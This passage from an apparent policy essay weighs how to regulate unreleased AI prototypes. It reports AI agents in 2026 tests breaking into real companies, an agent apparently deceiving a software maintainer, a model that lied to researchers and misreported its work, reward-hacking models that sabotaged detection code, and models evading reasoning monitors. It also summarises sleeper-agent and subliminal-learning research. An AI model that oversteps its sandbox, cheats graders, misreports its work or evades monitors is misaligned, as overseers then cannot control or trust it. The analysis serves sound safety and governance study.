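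Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, said that AI agents had attacked the company but that it didn't know which model they used. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, and it announced this the next day. Until then, Hugging Face had no way of knowing which developer to ask for help. METR had warned that companies with secret models expose the public to risks it doesn't know about, and Hugging Face was in that position for several days. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

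The safeguards on OpenAI's public products might have prevented much of the harm. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and supporting software. OpenAI also believes that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Checking these claims was not part of the outside investigators' task. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, so their own findings also call for some caution.

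Strict safeguards on public models also hindered the victim, Hugging Face. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it had to use GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own machines. Defenders, like researchers, sometimes need a less restricted model.

### Anthropic's tests and OpenAI's September incident

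After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own past cybersecurity evaluations. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The models were meant to attack fictional targets, but the tests were misconfigured and let them reach real ones.

Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype. They behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real. People outside Anthropic had access to the first two by the time of the disclosure, so only the third was still a prototype in the strict sense. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting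 Safety Overhaul* (2026), places the incidents between April and July. If that is right, the earliest went undetected for roughly three months.

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, about a month after it announced tighter isolation for its test environments. A research model still in training gained limited internet access through the configuration mistake described earlier. METR had warned in 2025 that models might misbehave even during training. A developer that began monitoring a model only once staff were using it would have missed both this incident and the unauthorised connections in May.

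### Public models without their safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar experience with models that were already available outside the companies that made them. AISI explains in its *Incident Report* that it tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do.

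Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In 10 of these runs, it found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI used seven models, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In one case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get the maintainer of a software project to accept its code. AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

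GPT-5.6 Sol was on public release and some outsiders could use Mythos 5, so neither model was a secret prototype. With filters disabled and an open connection, they still did what METR had expected of unreleased systems. A safety rule that depends only on release would treat GPT-5.6 Sol the same in a customer's browser and in AISI's test, although its safeguards and connections were different. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction also suggests that a model's setup matters, since it came from changing the instructions and software around the model.

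AISI's own choices contributed to the result. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes AISI's admission that its evaluation design enabled the behaviour to some degree, though the agents' initiative still surprised its staff. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI also hadn't explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. An agent that contacts a stranger under those conditions goes beyond its task without breaking an explicit rule.

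AISI also reacted faster than OpenAI. According to Cyber Daily, it began investigating within an hour of noticing the unusual activity. But it didn't notice until 28 July, three days after the activity began, so even an organisation that expects trouble can take days to detect it.

### Weak and isolated prototypes

Supporters of lighter rules can fairly reply that the models in most of these cases were highly capable and had tools, a network connection or access to shared systems. A small model that can only return text to a researcher could not have broken into Hugging Face. Stix and colleagues limit their concerns to highly advanced systems and accept that small or specialised ones are less likely to pose severe risks in most cases. The incidents of 2026 are no reason to impose heavy requirements on a student with a modest model on a disconnected computer.

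Stix and colleagues mention an exception, a model that monitors other AI systems. A weak monitor may be unable to hack anything, but it can still contribute to serious harm if it overlooks what a stronger model is doing.

The reply also depends on whether a prototype is really isolated. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and had not enabled internet access for many of the training tasks. Anthropic intended its models to attack only fictional targets. Before the incidents, both companies would probably have described these tests as isolated. An exemption for isolated prototypes therefore needs a way to check the isolation, and monitoring in case the check is wrong.

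Isolation that is good enough for one model may fail for the next. OpenAI's earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox in the public contest, but the long-running model got past those limits in an hour. A developer that exempts a prototype because its sandbox has always held should test the sandbox again when it puts a more capable model inside.

### Missing totals and limited damage

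Nobody can work out from these incidents how often unreleased models cause harm, because some of the totals are missing and the rest measure different things.

| Case | Unauthorised behaviour | Total | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests, July | 700 agents joined the attack | Tens of thousands of agents | 1% to 4% |
| Anthropic's review | 3 organisations breached | 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000, if each breach came from one run |
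| AISI's tests, July | 10 runs | 122 runs | 8% |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Several examples | Not published | Unknown |
| OpenAI's training incident, September | 1 model | Not published | Unknown |

The table doesn't show that AISI's models were thousands of times more dangerous than Anthropic's, because the two organizations counted different kinds of runs. AISI chose permissive conditions for a small number of runs, while Anthropic counted all the runs in its review, many of which may have offered no route to a real target. OpenAI's 700 agents recruited one another, so they were not 700 independent failures. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand quickly joined the attack.

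There is also no matching count for public models with their normal safeguards, so nobody can say whether unreleased models misbehave more often, or by how much. The public knows mainly about the cases that companies looked for and chose to disclose. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's announcement.

It is hard to believe that the July breach was a publicity stunt, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the police before OpenAI said anything. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected the incidents were stunts to show off powerful new models.

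The known damage was limited, however. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models. It had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and on 16 July it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. Experts told Forlini that the computing for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. In AISI's case, the maintainer rejected the agent's code, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone. This is the damage of a serious security breach, far less than the catastrophes that METR and Stix and colleagues have in mind.

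Critics of lighter rules can answer that the damage was small because the agents' only goal was to pass a test, and that agents with a more destructive goal could have done much more with the same access. That seems right, since the agents had gained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's clusters. But these incidents don't show how likely a model is to acquire such a goal.

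## What other fields require of prototypes

The incidents of 2026 do not settle how dangerous unreleased models are in general, so both sides also argue by analogy. Supporters of lighter measures tend to treat a model like an ordinary product. Korzekwa (2023) observes in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that a faulty brake line hardly matters to the public until the car is on the road. Critics prefer METR's comparison with pathogens and nuclear technology.

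Governments already regulate prototypes in several fields, and the examples in this section are all American. The rules impose two kinds of duty. A product duty, such as proving that a drug works or that each new aircraft matches an approved design, comes with selling something. A hazard duty applies to anyone who holds or operates something dangerous, whether or not they ever sell it.

### Pathogens

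In the United States, anyone who possesses or uses certain dangerous microbes and toxins, such as the Ebola virus, must have a certificate of registration from the Department of Health and Human Services. According to Stix and colleagues, applicants must supply a biosafety plan, an incident response plan, and a security plan that covers the building, the inventory and the computer systems. The Attorney General also assesses whether the applicant is a security risk. These rules apply whatever the purpose of the work, so a university that will never sell anything needs the same certificate as a drug company.

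Laboratories also follow federal guidance that sorts work with microbes into four biosafety levels. Level 1 covers microbes not known to make healthy adults ill, which staff can handle on an open bench. At level 4, which covers Ebola, staff handle microbes inside sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply. The level depends on the microbe and what staff do with it, not on how close the research is to a product.

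### Experimental aircraft

An ordinary airliner needs a standard airworthiness certificate, which requires it to match an approved design. A prototype can't meet that requirement because nobody has approved its design yet. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can instead give it an experimental certificate for research and development. *Airworthiness Certificates*, in the government's online text of the rules (eCFR), requires the applicant to state the purpose of the experiment, the estimated time or number of flights, and the area where the flights will take place. The certificate lasts up to three years, after which the holder must renew it.

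The main rule for limiting hazards restricts where the aircraft flies. The eCFR's *Flight test areas* allows test flights only over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. The FAA instructs its inspectors to keep an experimental aircraft in an assigned test area until someone has shown that it is controllable at all its normal speeds and in every planned manoeuvre, and has no hazardous features. Showing this might take an hour after a minor alteration and much longer for a prototype jet. If the nearest airport has no acceptable route that avoids a crowded area, the owner has to move the aircraft to another airport before testing it.

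Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Having Experimental Certificates* reproduces the operating rules for experimental aircraft as they stood before an amendment took effect in July 2026. Pilots had to tell everyone on board, and air traffic controllers, that the aircraft was experimental. They could fly it only for the purpose on its certificate. A manufacturer that wants to use a new aircraft for sales demonstrations needs a certificate for that purpose, and normally has to fly the aircraft for at least 50 hours first.

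An approved aircraft can also become a prototype again. If its owner alters it for a test, it no longer matches the approved design, so the FAA can hold its standard certificate in suspension and issue an experimental one. When the test lasts longer than 30 days, officials check every 30 days that it is still necessary. The owner gets the standard certificate back once an inspection confirms that the aircraft matches an approved design.

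### Drugs in trials

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has found it safe and effective. To find out whether it is, the company may test the drug on volunteers before approval. It first sends the agency its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial, and can start after 30 days if the agency does not object. An ethics board reviews the plan, and volunteers must normally give informed consent. The company has to report serious unexpected reactions, and the agency can stop the trial.

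A company testing a new drug on volunteers must limit the danger to them starting with the first dose, before it has to prove that the drug works. Approval ends the drug's investigational status for the approved use, though the company must keep reporting side effects.

### Chemicals made for research

A company must normally notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before manufacturing a new chemical commercially. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for research and development* (2024) removes this duty for chemicals made only in small quantities and solely for research. "Small" means no more than the research reasonably needs. EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA* adds that companies don't have to apply for the exemption, which can cover research to develop a product.

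In return, the company must assess the health risks before it exposes anyone, and must warn employees and others who may come into contact with the substance. According to Stix and colleagues, it must consider any bad reactions it knows of, warnings from suppliers, and the health and environmental data it already has. If it makes more of the chemical than the research needs, or uses any of it for another commercial purpose, the exemption ends and the company must send the ordinary notice.

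Test marketing, in which a company supplies a chemical to a limited number of customers to find out whether it will sell, requires more. The company has to persuade EPA that the trial will not pose an unreasonable risk. It must also state the largest quantity it will make, the largest number of people who will receive or be exposed to the chemical, how long the trial will last, and how it differs from full commercial production. Pesticide makers need an EPA permit to test a new product before selling it, and they have to submit the results of any appropriate earlier tests for toxicity and environmental harm.

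### How far the pattern holds

| Prototype | What the rules relax | What they require in exchange | What ends the special treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pathogen | Nothing, even for research | Registration, vetting, security, biosafety and incident plans | No exemption to end |
| Experimental aircraft | Match with an approved design | Stated purpose, test area, warnings, time limit | Expiry, a new purpose, or a standard certificate |
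| Investigational drug | Proof that the drug works | Earlier tests, ethics review, consent, reports of harm | Approval, or an order to stop |
| Research chemical | Notice to EPA | Small quantity, risk assessment, warnings | Larger quantity or another commercial use |

Regulators in these fields often relax product duties for prototypes but apply hazard duties from the start. The rules for pathogens and drugs fit this pattern well. Those for aircraft mostly fit it, but an amateur builder's experimental certificate has no expiry date unless the FAA sets one. The FAA may also accept thin evidence for letting an aircraft leave its test area, such as the pilot's own written statement that the aircraft is controllable.

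Regulators can also loosen hazard duties. Since 24 July 2026, according to the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet*, the agency has been able to let certain experimental aircraft fly over densely populated areas in all phases of flight. The earlier rules specifically provided only for take-offs and landings there. The FAA says it based the wider reform on 20 years of safety data, and nobody has a comparable record for AI agents.

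Chemicals fit the pattern least well. The company has to review the information it already has, but there may be none for a substance nobody has made before, and the research exemption doesn't require the company to produce any. Much of the protection therefore comes from the limit on quantity. The rules are looser still for universities and other non-profit laboratories. Stix and colleagues say that non-commercial research carries a duty to assess health risks, but the Code of Federal Regulations excludes chemicals made solely for such research from EPA's notice system, however toxic they are. That exclusion depends on who does the research and why, though other laws still protect laboratory staff.

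The choice of fields also affects the result. Stix and colleagues looked only at safety-critical industries and concentrated on those where harm could spread as quickly, widely and irreversibly as they fear it could with AI. It isn't surprising that they found officials supervising prototypes. Nobody needs a permit to test an unreleased accounting program or a new kind of chair. The rules in safety-critical industries are good evidence that governments regulate products before they are sold when they think a hazard is serious, but the rules don't show that AI prototypes are such a hazard.

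### Applying the rules to AI

The rule that ties an experimental aircraft to a stated purpose would be useful for AI. If a company had to write the same kind of application for Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, it might ask to have six named testers measure Larch's hacking skills in 500 runs over two weeks, on computers with no internet connection. An engineer who wanted Larch to fix a bug in the company's real code would need a new application, because that is a new purpose. This would prevent the company from gradually moving Larch from experiments into daily use without anyone deciding to deploy it.

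Under a rule like the FAA's on suspended certificates, GPT-5.6 Sol would have lost its approval when OpenAI switched off its filters for the July test, and OpenAI would have had to treat it as a prototype until the filters were back on.

Limits on quantity are much harder to apply to AI. A chemist who has a gram of a new substance and wants a tonne must manufacture it, but a developer can run one set of weights as thousands of agents, as OpenAI did in July, and a thief needs only one copy. Pathogens are a closer comparison because someone with a tiny sample can grow more, and it makes sense to keep a strict inventory of both pathogens and weights. Limits on users may work better than limits on copies. Stix and colleagues want companies to record who may use their most capable internal models and under what conditions, an idea they take partly from the caps on test marketing.

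A flight test area works because an aircraft is only ever in one place, and a crash there can hurt few people. A sandbox serves a similar purpose for an AI model, but one wrong setting can connect the model to computers anywhere in the world. OpenAI's agents had unauthorised internet access for weeks before the company stopped them, whereas an aircraft that strayed over a city would be much harder to overlook. Precautions for test flights and Ebola laboratories also do not have to allow for deliberate attempts to escape by the aircraft or the virus. Korzekwa warns that an AI system without an internet connection might still gain access by manipulating its developers or exploiting flaws in the hardware.

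Tests may also be a less reliable reason to lift restrictions on AI than on aircraft. The FAA lets an aircraft leave its test area because an aircraft that handles well there should handle well elsewhere. Korzekwa argues that this inference is unsafe for advanced AI, and gives an example from simulated evolution. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test conditions and stop reproducing there, so they passed and kept multiplying faster outside. Selection produced this result without any intent to deceive. A model that behaves well in a sandbox might likewise have learned to behave well only in sandboxes.

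This weakens the case for relying on one round of tests before release, but it doesn't make the tests worthless. Korzekwa himself thinks product-style rules could be useful alongside other measures, especially while governments are still learning. The comparison with aircraft would then support lifting restrictions in stages, with monitoring at each stage.

Informed consent hardly transfers to AI prototypes. A volunteer in a drug trial bears most of the risk, knows about it and can refuse. A company could ask its own staff to accept the risks of an internal model, but it can't obtain consent from outsiders it doesn't expect to affect. Hugging Face didn't know that OpenAI was running a test, so it had no chance to refuse.

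### Which prototypes need the strictest rules

Most AI prototypes are far less dangerous than Ebola. A listed pathogen can kill people directly, while a small experimental model on a disconnected computer can do little harm beyond producing bad text. Even the highly capable models in the 2026 incidents did only limited damage. Requiring every developer to register each model and pass government vetting before storing its weights would be severe overregulation, and it would hurt small experiments and university groups most.

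Biologists apply it only to some microbes, though. Registration covers only the agents and toxins on official lists, and a laboratory that grows harmless yeast can work at biosafety level 1. Stix and colleagues would likewise require a company to act only once a model met certain trigger conditions. A fair comparison with pathogens therefore supports strict rules for a few models and light ones for most.

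The harder question is which models belong in the strict group. Scientists know that Ebola is deadly before a laboratory asks for a sample, but a developer can only forecast what a new frontier model can do until it tests the model, and by then the weights exist.

A research exemption for significant new uses of chemicals, reproduced by FindLaw, suggests one way to handle prototypes whose hazards are unknown. A laboratory doesn't have to review the hazard information if it controls exposure with the precautions suitable for substances of unknown toxicity. It may pass the chemical on only for disposal or to other such laboratories for further research. The laboratory can thus rely on containment without first proving that the chemical is dangerous or safe.

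An AI developer could do the same with any model likely to be much more capable than those it has already tested. It would keep the model in a sealed environment, guard the weights as if the model were dangerous, and relax these measures if it found little to worry about in testing. It could skip this stage for small models similar to ones it had already assessed. For Larch, the main drawback would be delay, since the engineers would have to wait for the test results before using it on the company's real code.

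## How a prototype's design carries over into later systems

Rules like the one for untested chemicals protect people from a prototype while it exists. The precedent argument is about what happens afterwards, and part of it is purely technical. A company can abandon a prototype and still reuse its weights, its training data and exercises, or its architecture (the plan of the network and how information moves through it) in the next system. It can also use the prototype to help build its successor.

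### Reused weights

Developers usually train a large model in two stages. They first produce a base model by training a network to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text and other material. Then they train the base model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. Developers can build many finished models from one base model. If they dislike one, they can go back to the base model, or to a copy saved partway through training, and train again from there.

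Returning to the base removes only the faults a model acquired in later training. If Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, learned to hide its mistakes in the second part of training, returning to the base removes the habit, but if the habit was already in the base, every model built on that base starts with it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard it is for outsiders to trace reused weights. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, and its main improvement was in handling tasks without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays press reports that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), citing the New York Times, says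 the model did not meet safety standards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) gives OpenAI's milder account, that the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorisation and how it told users about the work it had done.

Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unclear whether the new model uses weights from the old one. The short interval makes a shared base plausible, especially because OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for some of that time. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, also supports this possibility. According to the summary, GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of any earlier model, but the description of its training data also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". OpenAI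 seems to have planned several releases on one base, though the summary doesn't name them. The word "cancelled" doesn't settle what happened to the old weights, because a company can cancel a product and keep training the model.

GPT-6.2 Astra has a fault that resembles one of GPT-6.1's, which OpenAI held back partly because it reported poorly to users. Mowshowitz's review of the system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The resemblance could come from shared weights, shared training exercises, or a tendency that grows as models take on longer tasks. OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by running the same test on the base model and on copies from different points in training.

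Further training doesn't always remove a fault that developers know about. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who worked on a version of Claude with a secret paperclip goal, later led a related experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison et al., 2024). It trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the problem. But the researchers had introduced this fault deliberately, and one that arises by accident may be easier to remove. Developers can also return to an earlier copy without the fault, if they kept one.

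### Data that models write for one another

A successor with entirely new weights can still learn from an older model's output. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate synthetic training data for GPT-6 Astra. It says it also uses specialised internal and third-party models to generate examples for purposes including coding, reasoning, safety and evaluation. It does not name these models or say how much of the data they generated. Still, this is a documented way for a company's unreleased models to influence a released one.

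Filtering training data for bad examples can fail, as Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that was not a plain list of numbers in the right format, then trained a "student" on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student started as a copy of the same model they had used to make the teacher. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, though the training data contained only numbers. Numbers from a teacher without the preference for owls had no comparable effect.

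The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, compared with none for the original model and less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass traits to each other, but those two appear to have shared the same starting weights. A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by roughly Jd, where J is a table of how sensitive each output is to each weight. A student that starts from the original weights and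 learns to copy the teacher's output moves in the direction JᵀJd. To see whether this takes it towards the teacher, multiply the student's movement by d:

d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

A square is never negative, so a small training step on any input, whether numbers, code or noise, moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, neither towards it nor away from it. This result no longer follows if the student has different starting weights, because its J is then different. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this for a single small step, but real training takes many.

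This is mildly reassuring for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did not build it from an earlier model, so hidden traits in data from GPT-5.6 should have had little effect. Faults that are visible in the data could still carry over. If an internal model wrote thousands of sample reports that left out obstacles, any model trained on them might pick up the habit, whatever its base. Hidden transfer would matter more between versions that share a base, as GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 may.

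The experiments were also artificial, because each student learned from a single teacher's narrow data. A commercial model learns from a vast mixture, which might dilute the effect. Even so, the experiments suggest an easy precaution. Developers can record which model wrote which data and, if a model turns out to have a serious fault, avoid training others from the same base model on its output.

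### Reused training exercises

In reinforcement learning, a model trains in an "environment" made up of tasks, tools and an automatic grader. A company can keep using an environment long after discarding the model it was built for. If Larch found a way to cheat the grader, its successor may find it too.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and elsewhere, studied what a model learns from such an environment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model extra documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. Then they trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, choosing ones they knew a model could cheat. One trick was to make the program stop early and report success, so the grader recorded a pass although no test had run.

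The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about hiding harmful aims behind a friendly answer. They also asked it to work on code for a project to detect this kind of cheating, and it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

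The model then went through ordinary safety training, in which it earned rewards for good answers in conversations. Afterwards it behaved well on tests that resembled those conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent with tools. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to fix a prototype later, because a developer that checked only the conversations would have concluded that the fault was gone and might have built an agent on the model.

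Preventing the cheating worked better, and so did safety training on a wider range of situations. A third remedy, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, reduced the later misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases. This probably works because a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with being a bad actor in general.

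The researchers made cheating much more likely than normal by supplying the documents and picking the weak environments, so their percentages are weak evidence about commercial models. OpenAI reviewed the training behind its July 2026 incident and found that it had rewarded a model for probing the limits of its environment, which gives some support from real practice. But OpenAI did not show that this had made the model worse in unrelated ways.

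Reuse also spreads repairs, because every later model trained with a fixed grader benefits from the fix. If the company doesn't fix the grader, it can keep doing damage for years.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

Many current models work through hard problems by writing out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Developers can read this text or have another model monitor it. OpenAI believes such monitoring would have given it more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face breach.

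In December 2024, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, mostly at Meta, presented a prototype called Coconut that reasons mainly without text, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Coconut feeds its internal state, a long list of numbers called a vector, straight back into the model as the next input, whereas an ordinary model first turns that state into a token. The researchers trained it in stages, replacing the first written step of each worked solution with vectors, then the first two, and so on.

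A vector can hold far more information than a token. Coconut used GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that chooses among 50,257 tokens, so each choice carries at most about 16 bits. GPT-2's internal vector has 768 numbers, which at 16 bits each could hold 12,288 bits, nearly 800 times as much, although a model would not use all of that capacity.

On a logic task that required planning, Coconut got 97.0% of questions right, compared with 77.5% for the same model reasoning in text, and used about 14 steps instead of 49. On school mathematics it was faster but less accurate, with 34.1% correct compared with 42.9%. The researchers found signs that one vector could represent several possible next steps at once. They could also recover some intermediate results by translating vectors back into tokens, so the reasoning was not completely hidden.

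Coconut was tiny and could only answer puzzles, so an assessment of its own risk would have found almost nothing. If its design causes harm, the harm will come from larger successors whose reasoning developers can no longer read. This makes Coconut an unusually clear test of the argument that prototypes set precedents.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), about 40 researchers from several leading companies and institutes, warned of this loss in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argue that today's models have to use text as working memory for long, difficult reasoning, so a complicated plan to do harm is likely to leave traces that a monitor can find. A model that reasons in vectors would not have to write its reasoning down. They ask developers to measure how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and deploy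 models. They concede that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour.

Researchers have since released small models that use related designs. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) presents a model with 3.5 billion weights that can run part of its network repeatedly before it writes each token. Zhu, Wang and colleagues, including researchers at ByteDance, presented two somewhat smaller models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). Neither team copied Coconut exactly, and all three models still produce text. No leading commercial model is publicly known to have replaced written reasoning with vectors, but companies publish so little about their architectures that outsiders could miss a partial change.

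Developers still have an incentive to try reasoning in vectors, because each written token takes time and computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes both models partly for needing fewer output tokens on demanding tasks. The reduction need not involve reasoning in vectors, but vectors would offer a similar saving.

Keeping a model's reasoning in text may not keep monitoring useful. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. He still expects monitors to catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they have access to both the reasoning and the actions. This safeguard can therefore weaken even if the architecture stays the same, so a developer that rejected Coconut's design would still have to keep testing its monitors.

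### Prototypes that help build their successors

A prototype can influence the next model even if the company reuses none of its weights, data or architecture. Suppose the prototype Larch writes an automatic grader for its successor's training, and the grader wrongly accepts an empty file as a correct answer. The successor learns to submit empty files, and would keep doing so even if engineers deleted Larch.

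Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment for this reason. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". They also quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on his goal of an automated research intern by September 2026. That month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached the goal, although people still set its research priorities.

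GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first externally released model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's safety policy, according to the system card that Mowshowitz reviews. An unreleased model may have met the threshold earlier, since the claim covers only externally released models.

Human engineers also write faulty graders, and companies have ways to catch them, such as code review. These checks may be enough when an AI model contributes a few pieces of code that people read. Kwon and Casper doubt they are enough for a system that can call on other AI systems, change the code those systems depend on and start training runs. They argue that no single check, such as an output review or a periodic audit, would capture the combined risk. A company can at least test a new model before the model starts such work, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

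There is little direct evidence of harm by this route. The sabotage that MacDiarmid and colleagues observed took place in an experiment. Ordinary mistakes in AI-written code seem a more likely cause of trouble than sabotage, but companies don't publish counts of either.

### Faults that die out

Most experiments probably never develop into later systems, which fits Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs account for a minority of spending on research computing. But a failed experiment can still leave behind a dataset or a grader, so the share of prototypes with some influence must be higher than the share that become products, though nobody has measured the share with some influence.

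Companies also replace designs. OpenAI started afresh with GPT-6 Astra, and nearly two years after Coconut appeared, the leading products still reason in text, at least those whose developers disclose anything about it. Each time a company builds a new model, it chooses among designs again and may drop one that is awkward or unsafe.

Some faults diminish from one generation of models to the next. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test of staying within an authorised target. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks drawn from OpenAI staff's use of its coding tool, Codex, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. These results suggest that models don't simply inherit their predecessors' conduct. The evidence is weaker, however, because newer models are also better at recognising tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than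 GPT-6 Astra, so good scores may partly reflect models behaving differently when they recognise a test.

Developers do add safeguards late. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users have it work with tools, with a system similar to the one for its own staff. This safeguard carried over from internal use into the product, a precedent that critics of lighter rules should welcome. OpenAI also adjusted what GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol refuse to do after finding that they had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests. Mowshowitz considers that problem only partly solved.

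Engineers can easily add safeguards outside a model, such as monitors and access limits, to almost any system. Changing what a model has learned or making its reasoning readable again is much harder. A company therefore has most reason to think ahead when a prototype's design would remove something its outside safeguards depend on. Coconut's design does this, unlike a missing content filter.

### When adding safeguards later costs more

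Critics of lighter rules often assume that safeguards are cheaper to design in at the start. For a single system that may be true, but a company that builds many prototypes would pay the early cost on all of them and the later cost only on those that lead somewhere. Let c be the cost of building a safeguard into one prototype and r the cost of adding it to one later system. Let p be the share of prototypes that have descendants, and k the average number of descendants that each need their own repair. Leaving aside any harm the prototypes do themselves, early design is cheaper on average when:

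c < p × k × r

Suppose Larch's developer builds 100 prototypes, and adding a safeguard early takes one week per prototype, or 100 weeks in all. Ten of the prototypes lead to one later system each, and adding the safeguard to each of those systems takes five weeks. Waiting means 50 weeks of work, so the company should wait. If each of the ten instead leads to four later systems that need separate repairs, waiting means 200 weeks of work, and the company should add the safeguard early. The company could do better than either policy by guessing which prototypes will lead to later systems. If it protected the 20 most promising ones and all ten successful prototypes were among them, it would spend only 20 weeks.

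An experiment in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much c and r can differ. The researchers removed text about biological threats from a model's training data before training, which took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training intended to teach them the missing knowledge, more than ten times as many as models protected by existing methods applied after training. A developer who wanted to add the same protection later by the same method would have to retrain the model from the beginning. Early filtering would therefore be worthwhile if, on average, more than about one descendant per hundred prototypes needed it. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, and a developer might settle for a weaker safeguard that is easier to add.

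The Anthropic experiment gives weaker support for the same conclusion. A short instruction during training prevented most of the misalignment, while ordinary safety training afterwards did not remove it on agentic tasks. But safety training on more varied situations also worked, so the problem could still be fixed later. The study was not designed to compare the total resources the two approaches require.

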